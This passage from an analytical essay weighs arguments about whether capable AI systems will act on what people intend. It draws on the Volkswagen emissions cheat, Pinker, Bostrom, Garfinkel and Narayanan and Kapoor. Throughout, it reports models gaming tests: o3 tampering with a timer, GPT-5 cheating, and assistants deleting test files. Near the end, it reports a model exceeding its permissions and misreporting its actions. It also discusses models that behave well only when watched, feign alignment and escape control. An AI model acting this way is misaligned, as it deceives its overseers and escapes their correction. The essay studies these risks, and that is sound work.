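| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit, depending on the route |
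| BMW X5 | generally at or below the limit |

Both Volkswagens met the emissions limit when tested on rollers. Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It admitted to using the software only in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The Volkswagen case is a poor parallel to a misaligned AI system in one respect. The cars did what the engineers who wrote the software intended, but went against the intent of regulators and of customers who thought they were buying clean cars. The case is also a counterexample to the premise that engineers aim at the function. Volkswagen's engineers needed a car that passed the test, and passing it honestly would have cost the company money and made the cars less attractive to buyers. The BMW suggests that the limit could be met, at least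 by a more expensive car.

The condition most clearly missing in the Volkswagen case was inspection that shows how the product behaves in use. Bridge inspectors don't have this problem, because a bridge can't be stronger on the days they visit. Once a product can detect the test, a good result shows only how it behaves during tests, however often the same test is repeated. The failure was also hard to notice, because the cars drove well and drivers couldn't see nitrogen oxides or trace anyone's illness to a particular car. Volkswagen was liable, and the affair eventually cost it more than €30 billion, but liability didn't deter people who expected nobody to find out.

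### Which conditions AI systems meet

Developers of AI systems only partly know the loads their systems will face. They can study records of how people use an assistant, but people can ask it for almost anything, and small differences in a task can greatly affect its behavior. GPT-5, for example, rarely cheated on Zhong and colleagues' short puzzles but cheated on most of their larger software tasks. A developer who had tested it only on the puzzles would have badly misjudged how well it follows instructions.

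Safety margins are harder still. There is no agreed unit for how far a model is from disregarding its instructions, so a developer can't build in twice as much obedience as the job requires. A developer also can't assume that a model which handles a hard task properly will handle an easier one. According to Russell, when a numerical limit on risk is proposed, companies say they don't know how to comply with one. Companies can filter the model's outputs or require a person to approve its actions. These precautions are valuable, but like a net under a bridge, they limit the harm from a failure without making the failure less likely.

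AI developers' greatest advantage over civil engineers is in inspection. They can run a model on thousands of tasks before releasing it, and a disaster in a well-isolated simulation hurts nobody, whereas civil engineers can't test a bridge by destroying a thousand copies of it. But a model, like Volkswagen's cars, may be able to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to cheat on emissions tests, but training on scores can produce such behaviour without anyone intending it, as when OpenAI's o3 tampered with METR's timer. The developers' honesty is therefore less of a safeguard than it would have been at Volkswagen.

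People who design AI models are less accountable than people who design bridges. They don't need a professional licence, and the law is much less settled on who pays for the harm a model causes.

Everyone can see the failures in some kinds of work but not in others. A programmer whose assistant deletes the tests will probably notice, complain and perhaps switch assistants. In work like this, AI is somewhat like bridges, and it is reasonable to predict that developers will fix the problem. That prediction is less reasonable where a bad result looks like a good one, as it did to the drivers of the Volkswagens.

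### Failures that people survive

LeCun's comparison also assumes that engineers get to try again. In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners in commercial service, broke up in the air within three months of each other. Investigators recovered wreckage from one and tested another Comet's fuselage in a water tank until it burst, which showed that repeated pressure changes were cracking the metal. Many people had died, but the aircraft industry survived and used what it learned to make later airliners safer.

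*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that this might not be true of AI. The essay responds to Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic and thinks developers can align AI if they only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. In that case, alignment would sit at the easy end of a chart by the researcher Chris Olah, on which the steam engine marks a low level of difficulty. The essay replies that steam engines improved through failures that killed at most a few people. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and others improved on it over several decades. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam vehicle of 1769 had no brakes, which pumps had never needed, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. AI developers might align one system and then build a much more capable one on which their methods fail, for a reason they could fix with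 a little tinkering. If that system can get past their tests and escape their control, they won't have the chance to fix it.

Several commenters on the essay were unconvinced. Two thought it misread the chart, which they took to rank problems by the total effort required, with no implication that AI would fail the way steam engines did. Another argued that AI development is more continuous than the jump from a pump to a vehicle, because developers train many smaller models of similar design before a large one and can learn from them. The same commenter added that a new and catastrophic problem could appear at any step, but that this doesn't make one likely at every step, especially if none had appeared at the last few.

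This last objection has some force against the essay's title, which says that people would probably still die. But it assumes that developers noticed any problems in the smaller models. Engineers at Tacoma could see the roadway moving for months before the bridge fell, whereas Volkswagen's cars passed their official tests for years.

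## Understanding what is meant and acting on it

People who claim that grasping what people mean takes the same intelligence as achieving goals usually have something like the paperclip story in mind. They think such stories contradict themselves, because the machine can outwit everyone on Earth yet gets a simple request badly wrong.

### Brilliant machines that make silly mistakes

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, made this objection in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). His Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from the book, describes several of the stories. In one, an AI system told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level floods a town. In another, a system told to make people as happy as possible puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. Pinker calls these stories self-refuting because they need a machine clever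 enough to rewire brains but so dim that it makes elementary mistakes about what people want. He says a robot would hear "Kill the light" and shoot the lamp only in a television comedy. Working out what a speaker means in context, he writes, "is intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install.

Earlier in the same article, Pinker argues against a different fear, that a very intelligent machine would want to dominate people. He replies that intelligence is skill at finding new means to a goal, and that the goals come from elsewhere. This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and it weakens Pinker's other argument. If being smart doesn't make a machine want power, it doesn't make it want to do what its users meant either. Pinker can say that a smart robot would know what "Kill the light" means, but he needs another reason to expect it to turn off the light.

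Pinker's view of intelligence also makes the stories less contradictory than he suggests. He describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of its own domain, and points out that a program can be superb at one task and useless at the next. If he's right, a system could be brilliant at chemistry and hopeless at interpreting requests. He could fairly answer that such a system wouldn't get far in taking over the world, since that would take skill with people as well as chemistry.

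In the Quillette interview *Steven Pinker* (2018), Pinker says that a system which pursued paperclips while oblivious to every other goal would be "artificially stupid". "Oblivious" could mean that the machine doesn't know people object to being turned into paperclips, or that it knows and gives their objection no weight. Only the first is a failure of understanding. Pinker counts the ability to balance conflicting goals as part of intelligence, and a factory manager who cared only about output would run a bad factory. But the manager has to balance output against safety because she or her employer wants both, whereas a machine with a single goal has no other goal to weigh against it.

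Pinker repeated the argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) and gave more space to the people who build machines. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, and he doubts that societies this careful would hand control of the world to an untested system. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprints a paragraph from his email exchange that year with the writer Richard Hanania, in which he complains that people who worry about AI pile one dubious assumption on another and ignore the countless nuisances of the real world. These may be good reasons to doubt the stories, but neither depends on what a clever machine would understand.

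The AI researcher Richard Loosemore had worked out the charge of contradiction in more detail a few years before *Enlightenment Now*, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He considers a machine that is supposed to make people happy and decides to rewire their brains so that they are happiest sitting in jars. If a person seriously proposed this, he says, most of us would question their sanity, so it is odd to call a machine superintelligent for proposing it.

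Loosemore also argues that a superintelligent machine would know its own reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities are rough and it has to cut its calculations short. Suppose the programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is exactly the sort of mistake a faulty design would produce. He says the story only works if the machine answers "I don't care". He thinks a machine that knew it was fallible but acted as if it were infallible would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, his version for an online forum, he is slightly more cautious and says the redesigned machine would "(probably)" be safer.

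A commenter on *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replied that a machine can be humble about its beliefs without treating its goal as possibly mistaken. Suppose the nanny's actual goal is to make human brains resemble, as closely as possible, a chemical state that it extracted from its training data. If the programmers protest that this isn't happiness, the machine can agree. It can also doubt whether it has the chemistry right or whether the drip will work, and revise its plan. But it has no reason to stop aiming at that state, because its goal doesn't refer to happiness or the programmers' intentions.

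Loosemore would be right about a machine that used its full understanding of happiness whenever it decided what to do, so the disagreement is partly about how designers would build the machine. He distinguishes two kinds of design. In the first, a separate component holds explicit goals, and the machine tries to maximise a number. In the second, knowledge and motives both emerge from many small elements adjusting to one another, and he expects context to influence everything the system does. He points out that nobody had built a generally intelligent machine of the first kind, whereas about seven billion people had intelligence of the second kind.

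This point looks stronger now than it did in 2014, because language models have no separate list of goals, and the same network holds their knowledge and produces their behaviour. But many of the seven billion people understand what others want from them and do something else.

Loosemore's disagreement with Yudkowsky over safeguards also depends on how the safeguard is designed. Yudkowsky had suggested that it would be a very good idea for an AI to check its goal against what its programmers say they intended, but warned that this check could also go wrong, because a machine that tries to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might find it easiest to rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. His question is a good one if the check is a rule that forbids any action until the programmers have agreed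 to it. But if the machine instead maximises the programmers' approval, Yudkowsky's worry is reasonable, because the machine would have a motive to get that approval by any means it could.

In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine, 2022), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell mentions a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He rewarded it for speed and penalised it for collisions that its front bumper detected, so it learned to drive backwards. The vacuum cleaner couldn't know what he had in mind, but Mitchell objects to imagining a superintelligent machine that is just as mechanical and has no goals until somebody inserts them. In people, she says, intelligence is bound up with goals, values, a sense of self and a social environment, and nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence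 without them. She expects a generally intelligent machine to develop goals through something like an upbringing.

Mitchell's argument is closer to the development claim than to the understanding claim, and it is less reassuring than Pinker's. Children learn their parents' language and come to know very well what their parents want, but many grow up to want other things. If designers can't directly insert goals, they have less control over which goals a machine ends up with. Mitchell concludes that nobody can even define the alignment problem properly without a better theory of intelligence.

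### From knowing to doing

The understanding claim can be set out as an argument:

1. A machine could take over the world only if it understood people very well.
2. A machine that understood people very well would know what its designers meant.
3. So a machine able to take over the world would know that its designers didn't mean it to.
4. So it wouldn't do it.

The argument is plausible as far as the third line, though one can quibble with the first premise, since a machine might gain power mainly through engineering. The fourth line doesn't follow without a further premise, that a machine which knows what its designers meant will do what they meant, and that premise is what is in dispute.

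Bostrom anticipates the objection in *Superintelligence*, where he imagines the programmers protesting that a superintelligent machine must surely understand that they didn't mean *that*. He agrees that it may, but says its final goal is to make people happy, not to carry out what the programmers intended when they coded that goal. It will therefore care what they meant only when this is useful, for instance so that it can behave as they expect until they can no longer switch it off.

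A year earlier, Rob Bensinger of MIRI had given the same reply in an essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. A superintelligent machine could no doubt work out what its programmers really wanted, but it would act on the answer only if somebody had made it care. Bensinger added that they would have to do this while the machine was still too limited to understand human wishes properly, because by the time it understood them, it would already have some other goal and might resist any attempt to change that goal.

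People can understand what someone wants without acting on it. For example, a con artist might phone an elderly woman and pretend to be her grandson, in trouble abroad and needing money. He has to know that she loves her grandson, that a crying voice will frighten her and that she will be too embarrassed to call her daughter and check. He also knows that she would never willingly give her savings to a stranger, yet he takes them anyway, and understanding her better would help him steal more.

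An insurance lawyer may be a closer parallel than the con artist, who isn't carrying out anyone's instructions. A family buys a policy that covers "storm damage", and a storm makes the river flood their house. The lawyer knows they thought they were covered for this, but she points to a definition on page 14 that excludes rising water. Her reading is as literal as that of the robot that shoots the lamp, but she doesn't misunderstand anything; she chooses that reading because her job is to save the company money.

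Defenders of the understanding claim might say that the con artist and the lawyer have human motives, such as greed or loyalty to an employer, which a machine wouldn't have. That's true, but lacking those motives doesn't automatically give a machine a motive to do what its users want. Something in its design or training has to explain what it does with its knowledge.

Anyone who answers Pinker by pointing to the gap between knowing and doing has to accept that the gap also counts against the classic argument's assumption that a machine will pursue whatever is useful for its goal. A programming assistant may know that breaking into a data centre would help it finish a job faster, but that doesn't mean it will try, just as knowing what users want doesn't mean it will do what they want. If its training has shaped it to write code in the ordinary way, it may have no tendency to search for the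 most effective possible plan and carry it out.

### Tasks full of unstated context

*Alignment is capability*, an essay published on the blog Off-Policy in December 2025, makes a more recent version of the understanding claim. It says that every task is full of unstated human context, so a model that doesn't pick up what people want isn't very capable. This is right for a great deal of work. If you ask an assistant to tell Tom you can't make it on Friday, it has to guess which Tom you mean, whether to give a reason and whether to suggest another day. An assistant that guessed badly would be useless as a secretary, even if it was very good at mathematics.

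"Every task" is too strong, though, because someone who asks for a proof of a precisely stated theorem, or for a way to break into a particular program, leaves much less to guess. Breaking into computers is one of the abilities that safety testers worry about most, and it requires a system to understand only a little unstated human context.

The essay also claims that differences between models on coding benchmarks reflect how well the models infer intent. This may be partly true. A typical task gives the model a short bug description written by a programmer who took a lot for granted, and asks it to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. A model that guesses what the programmer wanted has an advantage. But so does one that knows the programming language better, keeps track of more files or checks its work more carefully, and models from rival companies can differ in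 all of these ways. One way to test the claim would be to add the unstated context to every task and run the models again. If inferring intent explains the difference in scores, most of the difference should disappear.

Even then, a high score would show only that a model is good at inferring intent when this helps it pass, not that it acts on intent when this doesn't help. Zhong and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 showed that a model's cheating can change almost completely while its programming skill stays about the same. So two assistants could have identical coding scores but treat their users' wishes very differently.

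### What language models changed

When Pinker and Mitchell wrote, they didn't think existing machines understood much. Pinker mentioned a program that captioned a picture of a plane about to crash as a plane parked on the tarmac. Mitchell thought getting machines to grasp humanlike concepts was still the most important open problem in AI. Since then, language models have become good at ordinary requests. They interpret "Kill the light" correctly, and they can usually explain why a person who asks to be happier doesn't want to sit in a jar.

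Loosemore quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who in 2012 compared a superintelligent machine to a "Golem Genie" that could reshape the world but recognised only precise specifications of rules and values. The most capable systems built so far handle vague requests much better than that, which is awkward for some of the old warnings. Pinker was right on the narrow question of whether machines would understand what we mean as they became more intelligent.

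In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models should lead writers at MIRI, including Yudkowsky and Bensinger, to think alignment is easier than they once did. As he saw it, much of the old problem was to produce something programmers could use that would distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. He thought GPT-4 came close. It usually gives a sensible answer when asked whether people would be happy with the result of a plan. Developers could therefore use such a model to judge what other systems do, instead of writing down everything that people care about.

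They and their defenders replied that they had never expected a superintelligent machine to be ignorant of human values, and had said the hard part would be getting it to care about them. Barnett answered that he understood the distinction. His point was that people now have a usable description of what we value, which they used to lack and which anyone who wants to give a machine the right goal needs. He was not claiming that machines will act on our values because they know them. He has also made a simpler argument, that today's assistants both understand the instructions people intend and carry them out.

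The record supports the reply on one point. Bensinger and Bostrom distinguished knowing from caring in 2013 and 2014, years before GPT-4, so the distinction wasn't invented to explain GPT-4 away. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an older essay by Yudkowsky, also fits this reading. It describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that makes whatever outcome you specify very likely. As a safeguard, the device avoids any future in which you press a button to show that you regret your wish. In the story, something goes horribly wrong, and a burning beam falls and crushes you as you reach for the button. Because you never pressed it, the outcome meets the device's standard. The device hasn't misunderstood you, because it has no mind. The story is about how much of what you care about a wish would have to include before it was safe.

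But Barnett has a point here, because a language model offers a way to put much more into the wish. The smiley-face example also supports him. Yudkowsky imagined people training a neural network to recognise smiling faces, then giving a powerful machine the goal of producing whatever the network recognised. He argued that even after a million examples, one couldn't assume the network would exclude tiny molecular smiley faces. That worry is about whether training would produce the right concept, which is separate from whether a machine would care about it. A modern language model can easily tell a molecule from a happy person, so someone who took the example as a forecast about learned concepts should now be less worried.

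How much less depends on what happens when a system optimizes for the judge's approval. A model may answer nearly all our questions about human values correctly and still make mistakes on strange cases we never thought to ask about. If another system is rewarded according to that model's verdicts, it has an incentive to find those cases. OpenAI's scoring model had a harmless quirk of this kind, giving higher marks for mentioning goblins. Yudkowsky's network would have to judge a machine able to try possibilities no person had imagined. Sensible answers to ordinary questions are only weak evidence that a judge would stay reliable under such pressure.

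Barnett's side has a stronger case against Bensinger's point about timing. Bensinger expected that designers would have to fix a machine's goal before it understood what they wanted. But language models came to understand this while they were still weak enough for their developers to retrain them or switch them off. Developers can describe the behaviour they want in plain English, and a model can use what it knows about people to work out what the description covers. This removes one reason to think that designers would have only a crude goal to give a model, though it doesn't show that training will make the model act on the description.

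Developers may also need to instil less than the old stories suggested. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an assistant can follow instructions safely without sharing all of our values, and that the most important thing is its motivation to reject options such as escaping its developers' control. Such an assistant could have odd tastes in other respects and do little harm, whereas a small error in the final goal of a machine reshaping the world could be disastrous. Something still has to produce that motivation, because an assistant could understand perfectly well which options people want it to reject without being motivated to reject them.

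The two sides disagree more about Barnett's simpler argument. If assistants mostly do what people intend, that is evidence about their behavior as well as their knowledge, so it would be unfair to dismiss it by repeating that a system can know what people want without caring about it. Barnett's opponents mostly accept that ordinary training works on today's systems, but they predict that it will stop working once systems can make plans that people can't supervise. Barnett can reasonably ask what they would have expected to see by now if they were wrong. His opponents can reasonably question how much we can learn about such systems from the obedience of ones that people can supervise.

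### How to tell that a model knew

To show that an assistant knowingly acted against its user's intent, one would have to rule out several more innocent explanations. The assistant might have been unable to do what the user wanted, which is why the Codex paper's criteria for misalignment require that it could have produced the preferred output. Or the user's wishes might have been unclear.

*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* raises the second possibility about an experiment in which a language model carried out an insider trade, asking what reason the model had to believe that people didn't want the trade. The experimenters had also tried system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Prompts that strongly encouraged such behaviour brought the rate of misbehaviour close to 100%, and prompts that strongly discouraged it brought the rate close to 0%.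 A model that stops when clearly told to may simply have guessed wrong about how to weigh profit against the rules. This is harder to say of GPT-5, which still cheated more than half the time on Zhong and colleagues' larger software tasks under the stricter prompt.

Asking the model is useful too. o3's answers to METR about its plan to cheat show that it could recognise the plan as unwanted when asked, but not that it had the user's wishes in mind when it made the plan. Similarly, a man who cooks a prawn curry for a friend with a shellfish allergy may remember the allergy as soon as you ask him. He knew about it but didn't think of it while he was shopping, which is very different from wanting to harm her.

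Testers can learn more by changing one fact at a time. If they change only what the user wants and the model's behaviour changes to match, its knowledge of the user's wishes is affecting what it does. If the behaviour stays the same, the model may know what the user wants without acting on it, like the cook. Testers can also keep the user's wishes the same and change only whether the model has reason to expect anyone to read the record of its work. Suppose it takes a forbidden shortcut when it expects no reader and does the job properly when it expects one. Ignorance of the user's wishes can't explain the difference, because those wishes were the same both times and the model acted on them when it expected a reader. Testers would still want the instructions to say that the shortcut is forbidden whether or not anyone checks, since a model might otherwise take the lack of checking as a sign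 that the user doesn't mind.

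## Whether a system that ignores intent would be built and sold

The way developers train a system might make it do what people want, though knowing what they want doesn't. Ben Garfinkel argues for this development claim in detail in his interview with Lempel and colleagues. The interview also supports the release claim, that people won't use a system that ignores their intent. The two claims are easy to confuse because Garfinkel's main example, a robot that cleans houses, illustrates both.

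### How a system gets its goals

Garfinkel defines a system as having a goal if common sense would explain its behaviour by saying that it is trying to accomplish some task. In this sense, a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at a steady temperature, and its metal strip gives it both that goal and the ability to achieve it. Garfinkel makes the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers wrote rules for particular situations and procedures for searching through possible moves, which made the program both act as though it were trying to win and play well enough to do so.

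Systems that learn by trial and error are closer to the AI that people worry about. In reinforcement learning, a program starts out behaving almost at random, and describing it as trying to do anything isn't helpful. Its developers reward some of its actions. Gradually it begins to act as if it had an aim that fits the rewards, and it gets better at achieving that aim. Garfinkel thinks evolution worked similarly, since people don't have separate sets of genes for intelligence and goals. In his 2018 talk, he put the goal before the ability. His later account is more accurate, because a program that behaves almost at random doesn't yet have the goal that the feedback will give it.

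Deep Blue is a weaker example than it looks, because a programmer could quite easily separate its aim from its ability, even though IBM built the two together. A chess program of that kind has one part that scores positions and another that searches for moves leading to high scores. If a programmer reversed the scores, the program would search for moves that got it checkmated. Its opening moves would be useless, but most of the search would work as well as before.

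A commenter raised a similar doubt about language models in an online discussion after the interview. The commenter thought GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, looked like a system that developers first make capable and then point at a goal. Garfinkel replied in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that GPT-3's goal, insofar as it had one, was already to produce text that nobody would be surprised to find on the internet. To get better-than-human novels from it, he said, developers would have to change both its goal and its capabilities.

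Both views are partly right. GPT-3's goal and its abilities did take shape together. But while pursuing a goal that hardly anyone values for its own sake, it learned a great deal about law, chemistry and fiction, and developers could then put that knowledge to other uses with a little more training. So an ability learned along with a goal may survive a change of goal. Under Garfinkel's definition, a competent system almost automatically has some goal, because a system that behaves at random has neither competence nor a purpose. Whether it has its designers' goal is a separate question, which the cleaning robot example is meant to address.

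### The robot that only removes dust

Suppose developers want a robot that cleans a house as well as a human cleaner. They train it in a simulation, and the first version of their code rewards it for leaving less dust in the house. The robot learns to throw out valuable objects that are dusty and to rip open cushions to get at the dust inside. It doesn't straighten anything, because the code only rewards it for reducing dust.

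The developers then add a condition about throwing out the right objects, and find that they can't write code that separates rubbish from things worth keeping. An old envelope may be rubbish, or it may have the only copy of a phone number on the back. Every simple rule they try leaves out something the owner cares about.

They therefore need another way to convey what they want. Garfinkel mentions two that AI safety researchers were working on. In one, a system learns the reward from people's ratings, as in RLHF. In the other, it watches a person clean and works out what the person cares about. Until methods like these succeed, he argues, nobody will have a robot that even looks as if it is trying to clean a house, let alone one that anybody would want at home.

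Garfinkel rejects the deadline in the classic argument because if useful machines depend on better ways of conveying goals, a delay in finding those ways also delays the machines. He contrasts his cleaning robot with Yudkowsky's puzzle of how to get a superintelligent machine to put a strawberry on a plate without blowing up the world. He thinks the puzzle misdescribes how machine learning works, because developers don't first make a superintelligent machine and then ask how to get it to clean.

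Howie Lempel, who conducted the interview, asked whether the example works only because the robot has one narrow job. Garfinkel answered that generality is a matter of degree. The same robot could also go to the shop, check its owner's email and help plan military invasions, and he didn't see why adding jobs would separate its goals from its abilities. This answer is a little hasty, because the owner has unstated wishes about each new job, and how well the robot did is much harder to judge for some jobs than for others. The owner will notice a torn cushion the same evening, but may not find out for years that an invasion plan was bad.

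In the later discussion, Garfinkel divided his argument into two parts. The first is that goals and abilities develop together during training, so developers can see a bad goal emerging while the system is still weak. They would notice the dust robot's bad goal long before it learned to take over the world, and probably before it learned to operate a door knob. The second is that for many jobs, any hand-written reward is either obviously wrong from the start or soon turns out to be, so sane people won't build and deploy systems that rely on one until they have something better. One part can fail without the other, since developers might see a goal going wrong and carry on anyway.

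Garfinkel also expected developers to have moved beyond hand-written rewards by the time they could build broadly superintelligent systems that act with few limits. This is only half true so far, because the automatic tests that developers use to train programming assistants are much more like the dust reward than human ratings are. The assistant that deletes a test file, like the robot that rips open a cushion, is meeting its measure of success without doing what its designers intended. Unlike the robot, the assistant does enough good work the rest of the time for people to pay for it.

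### The city planner

Lempel then asked about cases where it is much harder to tell whether a system is getting the right goals. Garfinkel said that its goals and abilities would still be entangled, but that people would be more likely not to notice that they were gradually giving it terrible goals.

His example is Paul Christiano's city planner. Neither a hand-written reward nor training on a hundred well-planned cities would produce a decent planner. As with the robot, nobody would use an AI planner until researchers had made some progress on conveying goals. But that progress might be only partial, and then the system's plans would be coherent and look roughly like a human planner's while the system aimed at something slightly different. The council might not notice, because the consequences of a city plan are subtle.

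Suppose the planner has learned to please the people who judge its plans. Its drawings have plenty of trees and its traffic forecasts are excellent, because the judges look at those. The council has nothing to complain about when it approves the plan. Ten years later, the new district has no cheap shops, and old people can't cross the main road.

Such a planner is in Garfinkel's "unhappy valley", good enough to use but not to be right. The release claim, like the development claim, can be true of it, because its customers rejected the earlier, incoherent versions.

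Lempel suggested that a system might be aligned enough to work fine 99% of the time but not enough to always be safe. Garfinkel agreed that risk could remain, and added that a system's goal can match the designers' goal in the narrow setting where they tested it but differ from it elsewhere. He also pointed out that a system can do harm without having a wrong goal, just as human cleaners sometimes set houses on fire by accident.

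### What readers of the interview objected to

Elliot, a reader, accepted that goals and abilities develop together but thought this barely weakened Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments. He argued that a system could seem aligned throughout training and turn out not to be once it was extremely powerful, because being the most powerful agent on Earth is very unlike any situation developers could set up in training.

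Garfinkel answered that two things would have to go wrong. Methods that looked promising would have to produce systems willing to kill everyone, and people would have to miss the problem until they had built one. He doubted both. He thought a method of learning human preferences would need to be really terrible to result in mass murder. And if a method tended to make systems deceptive, he expected failed or minor deceptions to come first, because developers would be doing countless training runs over many years.

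He also said that the second point depends on AI improving gradually, and that the first could be wrong because of mesa-optimization, in which training produces a system that searches for ways to achieve a different goal from the one that training rewarded. Another participant in the discussion compared this to evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who want many other things.

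Garfinkel also distinguished between how hard it is to align AI and how dangerous it is to fail. If nobody ever worked out how to make a good robot cleaner, people might just go on cleaning their own houses. He worried about whether developers would build something disastrous by mistake in the meantime, and he thought this could be unlikely even if alignment was very hard.

Another commenter argued that the entanglement of abilities and goals counts against his view. If a system's abilities come only with certain goals, developers might know exactly which goal they want but be unable to train a powerful system that has it. They would still face a deadline, because eventually somebody would be able to build a powerful system with a goal that nobody wants. Everyone could agree not to build it, but the agreement might be hard to keep.

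Garfinkel accepted that this could happen. He wasn't very worried, because normally nobody has a reason to build a machine they know will destroy them. He could think of two exceptions: a state that wanted a doomsday machine to deter its enemies, and a group that wanted to end the world. He considered both unlikely. States would be slow to give up nuclear deterrence for something so untested, and apocalyptic groups are small and would probably lack the computing power and the engineers.

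This answer works well for a machine that will obviously kill its makers. It works less well for one that makes its owner a lot of money but occasionally does something the owner has forbidden, because companies have plenty of reasons to build such a machine.

Some readers also thought Garfinkel had been unfair to the people he was criticising. Soren, in *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, complained that several of the arguments Garfinkel attacked do not appear in *Superintelligence*, or in the earlier debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would advance. That would matter to someone judging Bostrom's book, but it doesn't affect the robot and city planner examples, which are about how developers work. Despite his criticisms, Garfinkel put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next century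 at between 0.1% and 1%, which he thought more than enough to justify a lot of work on preventing one.

### Failing at small jobs first

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of the release claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Columbia, 2025). They argue that an organisation won't let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable at less important ones, and that a system which takes commands too literally will fail at those. For example, a very literal robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor say this wouldn't be a matter of luck, because organisations generally require technology to prove itself on less important tasks first. They also expect market forces to favour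 well-controlled AI, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using.

The argument is convincing for a robot that steals in front of everyone, but less so for one that steals only when no one in the shop is looking. That robot will come back with the paperclips sooner than an honest robot that waits in the queue, and its owners may well decide it is ready for a bigger job.

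Narayanan and Kapoor consider systems that appear aligned until they have enough power to stop pretending. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. Financial controls and safety regulations would also limit what a deceptive system could do. These are reasonable grounds for hoping that people will detect deception, but they are separate from the argument about small jobs. A system that successfully deceives people in small jobs will earn their trust, so small jobs are a useful test only if detection works.

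The history of self-driving cars partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber eventually sold it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these results. But in March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, before customers had the chance to reject the technology.

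Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a case where market forces didn't correct companies that had arguably paid too little attention to the safety of their recommendation algorithms. After a car crash, people can usually tell whether the car was to blame, and if it was, its maker's reputation suffers at once. If a teenager who spends hours on several apps becomes depressed, it is very hard to say whether any of them was the cause. The harm from Volkswagen's diesel cars was similarly hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. This considerably limits the claim that a system that ignores intent wouldn't be released, because customers can punish a company only for harm that they can trace to its product.

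The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects AI to advance very fast, argues in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most careful adopters, such as hospitals choosing a tool to predict sepsis. The group says the least careful adopters determine how quickly AI is adopted. Its main example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. After an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owners took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

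Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody had given Grok control of anything important, and that the company did step in. But the public release came before the tests, the reverse of the order they describe. People can also rely on a chatbot for important work without any organisation deciding to trust it. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. A hospital may never have examined the chatbot its doctors use, even if it would spend months examining a sepsis tool.

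The reply also points out that the laboratories that make a new model are the first to adopt it. They face little regulation, know how to use AI, and have little to stop them from using their latest models straight away. A filter that works when a company sells a model may therefore come too late to affect what the model does inside the company.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. OpenAI had designed the model to do more complex tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its permissions without checking back for instructions. In some tests it also inaccurately described what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said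 it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

This is good evidence for the release claim. OpenAI held the model back because of its behavior, despite having a launch date and a developer conference coming up. It doesn't seem to have rejected the model for being weak. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set.

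However, OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be careful. Its models had already been involved in several incidents, AI companies were under growing scrutiny, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls that month for slower development. A company under less pressure might have chosen differently.

Disobedience does not always stop a release, either. OpenAI clearly has a standard for releasing models, but it sets that standard itself. In early September it had begun to release GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. One of those two, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also publicly available, despite its record of cheating in METR's tests.

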